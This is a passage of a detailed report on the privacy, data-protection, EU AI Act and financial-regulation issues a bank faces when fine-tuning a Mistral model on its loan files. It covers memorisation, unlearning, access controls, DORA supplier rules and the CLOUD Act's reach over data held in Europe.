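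Starting from a privately trained base model doesn't protect the fine-tuning data either, because the privacy guarantee covers only the data used to train the base model. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Google's model in the ordinary way, it revealed 46% of the details that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

### Deleting one borrower

If a borrower's file has to go, the bank can delete it from the archive in seconds. The weights have no entry for that borrower. The file nudged a vast number of them slightly, each later step of training started from the nudged values, and nobody can subtract its effect afterwards. (Whether the law requires the attempt depends partly on whether weights count as personal data.)

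Retraining is the dependable remedy. The bank removes the file and any synthetic cases based on it, then starts again from weights not trained on either. *QUAIL* (2026) puts retraining a model from scratch at weeks or months of GPU time. The bank would have less to do, because it can start from Mistral's original Small 4, which was not trained on the loans. At the rental price assumed earlier, repeating the 100-billion-token run would cost about $7,600, so the bank could collect deletion requests and retrain every few months. Testing and approving each new model might well cost more than the run itself. The bank would also have to destroy the old weights, the checkpoints and the earlier versions that Forge keeps.

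Unlearning is a cheaper substitute for retraining the model without certain text. Engineers train the finished model a little further so that it gets worse at reproducing that text while staying good at everything else. Tests can show that the model no longer repeats the text when prompted, but the information may still be in the model.

Compression has exposed this weakness. Many organisations run models with the weights rounded to 4 bits each. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such rounding restored up to 83% of what models had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning may move each weight by only about a millionth, and the rounding steps are some 800 times larger, so the old and new weights usually round to the same value. *DurableUn* (2026) reports the same problem in models trained with LoRA. Newer methods, such as the one in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through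 the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), are less affected by rounding. The bank could reasonably use unlearning as a stopgap until the next retraining, provided it tests the compressed model that its officers use.

### Who may query the loan model, and where its weights may go

In a well-run archive, a credit officer can open only the files their work requires. A model trained on the whole archive does not keep those restrictions. An employee who knows a neighbour's name, address and employer could enter them as the start of a record, and the model might fill in the rest. The safest rule is to limit access to people who are allowed to read all the files the model was trained on. If that leaves too few users, the bank could train a separate add-on for each division, using only that division's files.

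A model could also reveal details in ordinary use. When a former customer applies again, the new form repeats much of the old file, so a routine request can resemble the prompts used in an extraction test. The model's draft might then mention a divorce from twelve years ago that the officer had no reason to know about.

The bank can reduce these risks by controlling the program around the model. Officers could submit a form and get back a draft, with no box for typing other questions. The program could also log and cap requests, and withhold the word probabilities that membership tests often use. Preference training can help too. The Munich team trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to prefer text with the personal details masked. In one test, the number of times it produced a name from anywhere in the records fell from 5,469 to 18, and its task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701.

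Most of these protections stop working if the bank copies the weights to its branch in New York. The controls are in the program on the bank's server, and anyone with the weights can run the model without that program. They might also be able to remove the model's preference for masked text with further training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that extracting fine-tuning data often requires both the original and the fine-tuned weights. Anyone can download the original Small 4, so sending only the LoRA add-on is no safer, since it contains everything the model learned from the loans. The branch's administrators could also access the copy, and retraining in Europe wouldn't remove a deleted borrower's data from it.

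The bank would do better to keep the weights at home and have the New York branch send its applications there. The drafts would still cross the Atlantic, but one at a time and through the bank's own controls. If the branch needs its own copy, the bank could train one on rewritten or synthetic files, or with differential privacy. Before export, it could run the kind of test that Noor and colleagues used, planting invented borrowers in the training data and checking whether the model repeats them. It would also need a second set of invented borrowers, left out of training, to check how often the model produces matching details by chance.

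## Data protection law and the EU AI Act under each option

Two EU laws govern the bank's loan model. The GDPR protects the borrowers' data, and also covers the model's weights if someone could extract that data from them. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and adds duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. Where the bank trains the model changes several of its GDPR duties but hardly any of its duties under the AI Act.

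### Mistral's role in each option

The bank is the controller wherever it trains, because it decides why to build the model and whose files to use. It has to inform borrowers, answer their requests and assess the risks before training starts. Mistral's role depends on whether its machines or staff handle the files.

Mistral is a processor in a hosted run, even on bare servers that its staff never log in to, because storing personal data for someone else counts as processing it. Its standard addendum requires it to follow the bank's documented instructions, warn the bank if an instruction seems unlawful, and report a data breach "without undue delay". A processor may choose technical details, so a Mistral scientist can set the size of the corrections or suggest a mix of texts. The bank should decide, in writing, which borrowers' files go into the mix and how long Mistral keeps them.

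If Mistral used the files for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis. The addendum already makes Mistral a controller for automated moderation, which Mistral uses to enforce its terms. The addendum doesn't specify whether moderation covers training data, so the bank should ask Mistral whether moderation would scan the loan files.

If a Mistral scientist opens loan files in the bank's data centre, Mistral is probably a processor too, even though the data never leaves the building. The bank then needs a processor contract that covers this work. If the scientist sees only graphs and error messages without personal data, Mistral has no role under the GDPR. It also has no role if it only supplies software, unless the bank sends it personal data, such as a payslip in a crash log. In a private cloud account, the cloud company is a processor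 regardless of Mistral's role.

### Permission to train

The bank collected the files to grant and manage loans. Training a model on them is a new use, so the bank needs a legal basis for it and has to show that the training is compatible with the original purpose. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, because getting consent from twenty years of borrowers is hardly practical. The bank would have to name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh it against the borrowers' rights.

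The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has confirmed that companies can develop and deploy AI models on this basis. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* (Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues) reports that organisations welcomed this but had hoped for more practical solutions.

The bank may find it hardest to prove that it needs the data. If retrieval or training on invented files would produce equally good drafts, the bank doesn't need to train on real ones. Training locally helps with the weighing of interests, because fewer outsiders can see the files, but it doesn't help prove that the bank needs them.

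A benefits agency can't use legitimate interests as the legal basis for its official tasks. It normally needs a law that gives it the task, and has to show that training the model is necessary for that task.

The bank needs a further exception to use an officer's note about a borrower's illness, because the GDPR prohibits most uses of health data by default. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the EDPB's opinion on AI models does not cover sensitive data, automated decisions or impact assessments, so it won't help the bank here. That gives the bank another reason to remove such notes before training.

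The GDPR's rules on automated decisions could apply once the model is in use. They allow such decisions only in limited cases, with safeguards such as a right to human review. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If officers sign whatever the model drafts, a court could apply the same reasoning to the drafts.

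### When the weights count as personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, EDPB (2024) addressed when an AI model is anonymous, one of the questions the Irish data protection authority had asked. According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, even indirectly, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their data through queries.

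National authorities judge each model separately, but they should take "utmost account" of the opinion, according to slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025). A loan model trained on raw files would probably fail the test, because similar models have often reproduced private records. A model trained on rewritten files or with strong differential privacy would have a better chance, but the bank would need to show test results to the authority.

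The answer can also depend on who has access to the model. The opinion allows authorities to treat an internal model that only employees can query differently from one that anyone can download. The bank might therefore have a reasonable case for the model on its own server, but a much weaker one for a copy of the weights that someone else holds.

A later ruling may help suppliers more than the bank. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. The case concerned coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. By the same reasoning, Mistral could argue that loan files with coded names aren't personal data in its hands if it has no realistic way to identify the borrowers. The bank can't make this argument if it keeps the key to the codes.

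The GDPR may also change. According to Agent Liability EU, the European Commission presented two packages on 19 November 2025, one of which would amend the GDPR. The other, on the AI Act, became law in July 2026 and leaves the GDPR largely unaffected. The bank should check the status of the GDPR package before it chooses a legal basis.

If the weights contain personal data, the GDPR applies to every copy. Mistral would then be a processor for the checkpoints it stores as well as for the files. If the training was unlawful, an authority could order the bank to delete the model, even if the model has never left the bank's data centre.

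### Transfers and erasure

In a hosted run, Mistral or a sub-processor may transfer personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), either by sending it to a server elsewhere or by letting staff outside the area open it remotely. On-premises training avoids these transfers unless Mistral's engineers log in from outside the area.

The bank can still make a transfer itself, for example by sending weights that contain personal data to a subsidiary in New York. The transfer rules may not apply to a branch there, because it is part of the same legal entity, but the bank still has to keep the data secure.

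Borrowers can demand erasure in several situations, such as when the bank no longer needs their data or when they successfully object to training based on legitimate interests. Exceptions include records that another law requires the bank to keep. The bank may therefore have to keep a loan file in its archive but have no legal reason to keep using it in a model.

The GDPR gives a bank one month to respond to an erasure request, and up to two more if the request is complex. A bank that retrains its model only every few months could easily miss that deadline. It could filter the model's answers until it retrains, though a data protection authority might not accept that as erasure.

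Under the addendum, Mistral forwards any request it receives to the bank and gives "commercially reasonable assistance". After a hosted run, the bank has to get Mistral's copies deleted as well as its own.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a model

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Mistral has duties of this kind for its base models, and a customer that changes a base model enough can become subject to them too.

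Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, about 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models, that substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

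The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The table compares the two example runs from the discussion of on-premises training with two larger jobs.

| Job | Operations | Compared with the Commission's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4, 100 billion more tokens | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 11% of the fallback |
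| Large 4, 100 billion more tokens | 2.9 × 10²² | 88% of the fallback |
| Small 4, 1 trillion more tokens | 3.6 × 10²² | 108% of the fallback |
| New model from scratch, 6 billion active weights, 10 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²³ | 3.6 times the 10²³ test for a general-purpose model |

The Large 4 run looks uncomfortably close to the fallback threshold, which it would cross at about 113 billion tokens. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates, which is wider than the gap.

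But the bank probably shouldn't use the fallback for Large 4, because it can estimate the original compute. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, Mistral's two months of training on 4,000 GPUs would come to about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is nearly 3 × 10²⁴, and the bank's run is about 1% of it. Faster chips would raise the original figure, possibly above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The bank's share would then be even smaller.

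For Small 4, the bank can compare token counts, because each token takes about the same compute in Mistral's training and in its own. The bank would cross the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as Mistral did. The small language models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. If Small 4 was trained on only 3.3 trillion, the threshold would be 1.1 trillion, 11 times the number in the example run.

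A bank could wrongly conclude that its training run exceeds the fallback threshold if it counts all of the model's weights. The Commission's shortcut counts them all, which suits only models that use every weight for every token. Small 4 uses only some of its weights for each token, so the shortcut gives 7.1 × 10²² operations for the example run, more than twice the fallback threshold and about 20 times the real figure.

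For an ordinary model, the bank has to count only the compute that directly updates the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it would also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded examples, but it can leave out evaluations.

A model trained from scratch has no original to compare with, so the Commission generally treats it as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language. A customer that places such a model on the market has the full set of duties, even if it paid Mistral to develop it. A small model trained only on the bank's two billion tokens would be far below the compute threshold, and probably wouldn't be general enough to count either.

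The location of training could matter if a modification is above the threshold, because the Commission then has to decide who made it. The Commission regards control of the weights as a potentially important factor. A bank that trains on its own servers clearly controls the weights. If Mistral runs the job and keeps the weights, Mistral may count as the one who modified the model.

A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and public summary also cover only the data it added, so a bank that trained on loan files would have to publish a description of them but not the files themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models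 under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them.

### Models that never leave the organisation

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that using a general-purpose model internally can still count as placing it on the market if the process it is used in is essential for a product or service to third parties, or affects people's rights in the EU. Drafting loan assessments probably meets both conditions, while helping the bank's programmers search old code might meet neither.

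The Act also covers "putting into service" AI systems, which combine a model with the software through which people use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that this term is defined to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Pistillo, writing mainly with AI developers in mind, calls the treatment of internal use an open question and discusses an exception for systems made solely for scientific research. A bank's lending system wouldn't qualify for that exception.

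### Why lending and benefits are high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One is assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect fraud. Another is use by or for public authorities to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them. The category depends on what the system is for, so the loan model is high-risk whether the bank trained it on its own premises or on Mistral Compute.

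The same bank may use some systems that are on the AI Act's high-risk list and others that aren't. A tool that searches its compliance manual isn't on the list. A model that assesses only companies' creditworthiness probably isn't either, but one that assesses a self-employed fisherman's is.

The AI Act exempts some preparatory work, but never when the system profiles people. The bank's loan model profiles applicants because it automatically evaluates their financial situation, so it is not exempt even if it only prepares a draft for an officer.

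Some AI tools used in public decisions fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, gives tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of such systems where bias can occur.

A bank that builds its own lending system is normally both the provider and the deployer, or user, of that system. As provider, it has to manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, design for human oversight and assess the system before use. As deployer, it has to monitor the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights. A benefits agency would have much the same duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who turns another company's system into a high-risk one may also become its provider. A bank could take on a provider's duties this way by adapting a ready-made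 Mistral assistant for lending.

The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties. The National Law Review reports that the duties for uses such as credit assessment now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, but warns against treating the change as a general pause.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force, including new rules on using sensitive data to check for bias |
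| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models; new systems must mark generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 must also mark generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
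| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The marking rule may already affect the bank, because its system generates text. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the extra time for older systems doesn't cover other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

If the bank puts its lending system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if it significantly changes the system's design after that date. Retraining the model without one borrower's file probably isn't such a change, but replacing Small 4 with Large 4 might be. A public authority has to comply by August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

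### Whether local training means compliance

If a bank uses Forge to train on its own servers and keeps Mistral's staff away from the files, it needs no processor contract with Mistral for the training run and avoids Mistral's sub-processors and their data transfers. To that extent, the analysts who recommended Forge on legal grounds were right. The bank still needs a legal basis for processing personal data, though, and training this way doesn't make the model's weights anonymous. Lending also remains on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

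The strongest legal argument for local training comes from the rules on bias checks. To find out whether a lending model treats disabled applicants unfairly, a bank may need to know which applicants are disabled. The European Union allows banks to use sensitive data for this purpose only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", and the bank must delete the data after correcting the bias.

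Lawyers could argue that a processor isn't one of these "other parties", but a cautious bank would run the check on its own machines, without Mistral's scientists present. It could still do the rest of the training elsewhere.

A bank that trains on its own cluster takes on work that a processor would otherwise share. When Mistral hosts the training, the bank can rely on it to secure the servers, report breaches there and help with the risk assessment. On its own cluster, the bank has to detect breaches itself. It must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach that puts borrowers at risk. It also has to keep the logs and training records it will need to defend the model.

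The bank will still need information that only Mistral has, such as the base model's known weaknesses. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for free, open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so Mistral can't use Small 4's open licence to avoid the agreement.

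Mistral probably owes the bank the full documentation for Large 4, wherever the bank trains. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from supplying documents to companies that build on them, unless the model carries systemic risk. But the Commission doesn't treat a licence as open-source if some commercial uses require a separate licence, and Large 4's licence requires one for companies that sell hosted models.

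## What financial regulators require

Besides data protection law and the AI Act, a bank must follow financial rules, many of which concern its suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually known as DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It is meant to keep financial services running and their data safe when technology fails or is attacked. The bank stays fully responsible for compliance, whatever its supplier does.

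DORA's supplier rules cover contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Renting GPUs from Mistral Compute is clearly an ICT service. If Forge software running on a bank's own servers doesn't count as one, the bank could avoid most of these rules by training on-premises.

### Does software on the bank's own servers count?

DORA defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. A program that a bank's own staff run on the bank's own machines looks more like a product than a service. In April 2024 someone asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, whether a software licence for use on a firm's own premises meets the definition. The EBA rejected the question that July because an answer to a related question was forthcoming.

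The European Commission wrote that answer, *DORA030*, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, published it. The Commission confirmed that the definition is deliberately broad and left each firm to assess its own services, but didn't mention on-premises software. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, rejected a question about whether the exit rules apply to off-the-shelf software licences.

In guidance for a trial run of DORA reporting, the three European Supervisory Authorities (2024) excluded one-time purchases that come without ongoing maintenance, support or updates. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) reads this as confirming that a service must be ongoing to count under DORA. A licence that includes support and updates would then count.

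The second is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), which sets out the forms banks use to record their ICT contracts. It lists 19 types of service, and describes type 13, software licensing, as "Provision of software run on premises". The law firm CMS argues in *EU's final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* that the forms widened DORA's reach. Type 13 would be pointless if on-premises software never counted as an ICT service, though a lawyer could object that a list of codes can't change the definition in the main regulation.

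A Forge licence with continuing support is almost certainly an ICT service, although only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. Installation and maintenance have their own code, and so does consulting, which probably covers the work of Mistral's scientists.

A free download of Mistral Small 4 is a fixed file that comes without support, so a bank that trained it with its own tools would probably have no ICT service from Mistral to record. The bank would still have to manage the risks of using the model.

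### Critical functions

DORA sets basic duties for every ICT contract and much heavier ones for services that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its failure would put the bank in breach of its licence or financial law. Each bank decides which of its functions qualify.

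Lending would normally count as a critical function at a bank that depends on loans for its income. Whether the loan model supports that function depends on how loan officers use it. During a pilot, they can write assessments by hand if the model fails. Three years later, with half as many officers, they might not keep up. Training is harder to classify, because lending continues if a training cluster is down for a week, but a badly trained model could worsen thousands of decisions. A cautious bank would treat both the model and its training as supporting lending once the model's drafts influence real decisions. The bank has to tell its supervisor about planned contracts for critical functions, and when an existing function becomes critical.

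### The register and the contract

A bank must keep a register of all its ICT contracts, report on new ones at least once a year, and hand over the full register if its supervisor asks. On the forms, the bank must state how sensitive the stored data is and, for critical functions, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether the work could be brought back in-house. The loan files would presumably get the highest of the three sensitivity ratings.

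For critical functions, the register also includes subcontractors whose failure would impair the service. The direct supplier has rank 1, and companies further down the chain have higher numbers. If Mistral trains the loan model in another company's building, Mistral has rank 1 and that company probably has rank 2. A bank would therefore have good reason to insist on knowing who owns the site and the machines.

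Before signing, a bank has to check for conflicts of interest. For BNP Paribas and HSBC, that check would include the loans both made to Mistral for its GPUs.

Every ICT contract must specify, among other things:

- what the supplier will do, and the countries or regions where it will provide the service and store and process data
- how the bank gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends
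- what help the supplier gives after an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand
- when the bank can terminate, and the supplier's duty to cooperate with the bank's supervisors.

The supplier must also warn the bank before it changes a location, which Mistral's standard notices don't promise for existing sub-processors.

Contracts for critical functions also need precise performance targets, tested contingency plans and "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank and its supervisor. The restricted yearly audit in Mistral's standard data protection terms would fall well short of those rights, so the bank would need a separate DORA annex. If inspecting a shared cluster would affect other customers' rights, the bank and its supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Banks can also audit a supplier jointly.

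Delegated Regulation 2025/532 sets detailed rules on subcontracting for critical functions. According to Annerton's *DORA Monitor* (2025), the Commission rejected the authorities' first draft because its conditions for chains of subcontractors went beyond what DORA allowed. DORA still requires banks to consider whether a long chain would stop them, or their supervisor, from monitoring the work.

### Concentration and exit

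A bank must consider whether a contract would tie it to a supplier that is hard to replace, or leave it with several critical contracts with the same supplier. The European Parliament and Council decided against fixed caps on such dependence, so a bank may rely heavily on one company if it has weighed the alternatives.

In a hosted Forge project, Mistral could supply the base model, the training software, the GPUs and the scientists. With on-premises training, Mistral does not supply the GPUs. Adding a second cloud may spread the risk less than it seems to, because Microsoft is renting Mistral's European GPUs for its own services. A bank that keeps Azure as its fallback should ask whether the fallback would run on the same machines.

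For critical functions, the bank must have an exit plan and test it, and its contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. Mistral's terms for purchases through a reseller set a seven-day deadline to destroy every customised model, which is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The plan for the loan model should cover the weights, the cleaned data, the test cases and the settings needed to train it again. The bank could test the plan convincingly by loading the weights on another company's machines, running the test cases and retraining a small version without Forge.

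### Which cloud companies supervisors have designated

DORA lets the three EU authorities designate suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector and supervise them directly. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported the first 19 designations, in November 2025. The authorities started from the banks' own registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

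The law firm Pinsent Masons identifies the cloud providers as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP. PwC Legal's summary of the list also includes IBM, Capgemini and the data-centre company Equinix. Mistral wasn't among the 19 on the list. The authorities update it every year, so a bank should check the latest version.

Designation allows an EU supervisor to inspect the company and recommend changes, but it is neither a ban nor a seal of approval. A bank that uses Mistral doesn't benefit from that extra scrutiny and has to rely more on its own checks. National supervisors may have powers too. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, can inspect suppliers it considers systemically important and impose coercive fines of up to €2.5 million on those that don't cooperate.

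### Foreign clouds are generally legal

EU finance law generally doesn't keep banks' data out of foreign clouds. DORA imposes no "data localisation obligation", according to its preamble. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months if banks are to keep using it, but it may still provide the service from elsewhere.

When a bank signs with a supplier outside the EU for a critical function, DORA requires it to consider whether the supplier complies with EU data protection rules and how well the supplier's country enforces the law. This assessment includes foreign powers to demand data, such as those under the US CLOUD Act. The bank may then refuse American clouds, but that is its own decision about risk.

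Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India, and it later set a similar rule for digital lending. These localisation rules apply however carefully a bank assesses the risk of storing the data elsewhere. A bank that trained a model on data from Indian digital loans would have to check where every copy is stored, including checkpoints and backups.

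The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. The guide isn't binding, but a bank should expect its supervisors to ask about it. The ECB recommends that banks list the countries where their data may be held, assess how hard it would be to leave a supplier, and avoid relying only on the supplier's certificates. These recommendations are directly relevant to Mistral Compute and to a private cloud account, and much less so to a cluster that the bank owns.

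DORA's detailed security rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, apply in every location. They require banks to have rules for encrypting data in storage, in transit and, where necessary, in use. If encryption in use isn't possible, the bank must process the data in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures. This gives the bank a regulatory reason to ask Mistral for confidential computing, or for machines that no other customer shares.

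In Germany, BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025) offers non-binding help with applying DORA to AI, including the rules on suppliers and subcontractors.

### Validating the loan model

Supervisors also expect a bank to show that its models work. The EBA's guidelines on loan origination, in force since 2021, cover automated models that assess creditworthiness. A bank must understand such a model's data, assumptions and limits. It must also look for bias, keep results traceable and check performance regularly. Stricter rules apply, including supervisory approval, if the model's output is used in the ratings that determine how much capital the bank must hold. The ECB's guide to models used to calculate capital requirements, revised in July 2025, has a section on machine learning.

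These rules suit scoring formulas better than models that generate text. Validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but a draft assessment can reach a sensible conclusion and still contain an invented salary, so they would have to check drafts against the files. If 2% of drafts contain a serious fabrication, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 0.2% chance.

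Each loan file ends with the repayment record, so training on complete files exposes the model to the outcomes of those loans. The validators should test only on loans held back from training, with the outcome removed from each file. They should be independent of the team that built the model, so the Mistral scientists who trained it can't validate it. The validators need to repeat at least some of these tests after every retraining, including one done to remove a borrower's data.

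On-premises training makes validation easier because the bank already has the data, the weights and the logs. It doesn't give the bank information about the text Mistral used to train the base model, which validators may want wherever the training runs.

### The British version

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, is clearer about on-premises software. SS2/21, its policy on outsourcing and third parties, lists bought software and off-the-shelf machine-learning models as examples of supplier arrangements that aren't outsourcing. Banks still have to assess the risks of these arrangements and apply suitable controls. A bank running Forge under licence in a London data centre would therefore have to do both, even if no data left the building. The PRA doesn't require banks to keep data in the UK, but asks them to choose locations based on risk.

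The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Those banks should make sure that a supplier's model meets the same validation standards as one they built themselves, and then validate how they use it. Mistral's test results would help a bank check the model against those standards, but not validate the bank's own use of it.

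### The loan model in three places

The table applies DORA's rules to the loan model, assuming that it supports a critical function.

| | Mistral's own clusters | Mistral Compute | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | Computing, software and staff, with every data location | The same, plus a clear split of tasks for the chosen tier | Forge licence, support and any scientists; hardware maintenance separately |
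| Audit | Access to Mistral's sites, systems and records | The same, though the bank can also keep its own job logs | The bank audits its own cluster, and Mistral's development and support of Forge |
| Exit | Retrieve data, weights and records; find other GPUs and tools; confirm deletion | The same, but a bank on bare servers can more easily move its own software | Data and weights are already in-house; replace Forge's tools |
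| Concentration | Mistral may supply the model, software, GPUs and staff | The same, with less reliance on staff if the bank runs its own jobs | Mistral supplies the model and software |
| Incident reporting | The bank reports, but depends on Mistral to detect and explain the problem | The same, apart from what the bank's own monitoring detects | The bank detects, investigates and reports |
| Running the cluster | Mistral does the work, and the bank supervises it | Mistral runs the hardware; the tier decides the rest | The bank handles patches, access, backups, recovery tests and staffing |

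If the bank used a private cloud account, it would need contract terms with both the cloud company and Mistral. The cloud company might be one of the five designated providers, but the bank would still have to do its own checks.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are the same everywhere. A bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final one within a month after that. Mistral's standard promise to report data breaches "without undue delay" is too vague for this timetable, so the bank should agree with Mistral on a deadline in hours. The Commission proposed changes to DORA in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025) marks them in the text. A bank should check the status of these changes before it writes its procedures.

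Training on-premises simplifies audit and exit, but the bank must then prove that it can run a GPU cluster safely. A large bank with its own data centres may already have most of the staff and procedures it needs, but a small one could easily end up with a less secure system than Mistral's.

### What BNP Paribas, HSBC and AXA have done

Financial companies' own announcements are mostly about inference, which is a much smaller step than training on customer files. Apart from the unnamed hedge fund, Mistral has not publicly said that it trained a model for any financial firm.

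The insurer AXA says its in-house assistant, Secure GPT, began in 2023 on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Secure GPT ran inference on another company's models. AXA is reportedly also a Mistral customer, but it doesn't seem to have announced any training with Forge.

HSBC announced a multi-year agreement with Mistral in December 2025, more than three months before Forge's launch. The bank said it would host Mistral's commercial models itself and use them for work such as financial analysis and translation, and possibly later for lending. This supports the case for keeping models in-house, but HSBC described using the models for inference, and the agreement didn't involve Forge.

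BNP Paribas has disclosed the most extensive work with Mistral. In July 2024 it announced an agreement giving all its business lines access to Mistral's commercial models. A year later it described an internal platform, running on GPUs in its own data centres, that offers Mistral's models alongside open-source ones. This is also inference, but the bank said it planned to add models trained on its own data for particular uses. The plan predates Forge, and BNP Paribas didn't specify whose software it would use for the training.

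## What public bodies require, and which governments can reach the data

A European bank may use a foreign cloud once it has weighed the risks, but French law requires state bodies to choose cloud services that protect their most sensitive data from foreign governments. The main worry is the CLOUD Act, an American statute.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data in Europe

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while Microsoft was contesting a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a company that offers communication, storage or computing services to the public must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Storing files in Lyon therefore doesn't protect them if an American company controls the storage.

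US authorities need jurisdiction over the company, which they always have if it is based in the United States. A foreign company can fall under US jurisdiction if it has an office there or does enough business with American customers, and courts judge each case on its facts. The company must also have the data or control it. Courts generally find control where a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and some find it wherever the company could get the data in practice. An American parent usually controls what its French subsidiary stores. An American subsidiary often has no right to its French parent's files, but a court might still find control if the subsidiary's engineers can open those files from California.

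American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, to get the contents of files. The French cloud company Numspot correctly warns potential customers that no contract can remove the risk of American access, but it doesn't mention the warrant. Intelligence agencies work under a separate law, FISA, in proceedings that are mostly secret.

Encryption helps if only the customer has the key, but it helps much less during a training run, when the server has to decrypt the files. An agency that wants to train on someone else's machines therefore needs to know who controls the company running them.

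On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate committee investigating public procurement. When asked, he said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He added that this had never happened, and that Microsoft contests demands it considers unfounded.

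That record should reassure an agency whose files are of little interest to American investigators, but it is less useful to a defence ministry, which has to plan for rare requests. A later Sénat report, on a bill to protect data that public buyers keep in the cloud, concluded that the inquiry had exposed a real risk that foreign authorities could intercept data.

Countries other than the United States also demand data stored abroad. A court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud, a French company with business in Canada, to give the Canadian federal police data stored on servers in France. According to a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale, obeying would break France's blocking statute, which restricts handing information to foreign authorities, and refusing could bring penalties in Canada. The order was apparently still open to appeal when the question was asked. Other French suppliers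 with offices abroad could face similar orders, even if their headquarters are in France.

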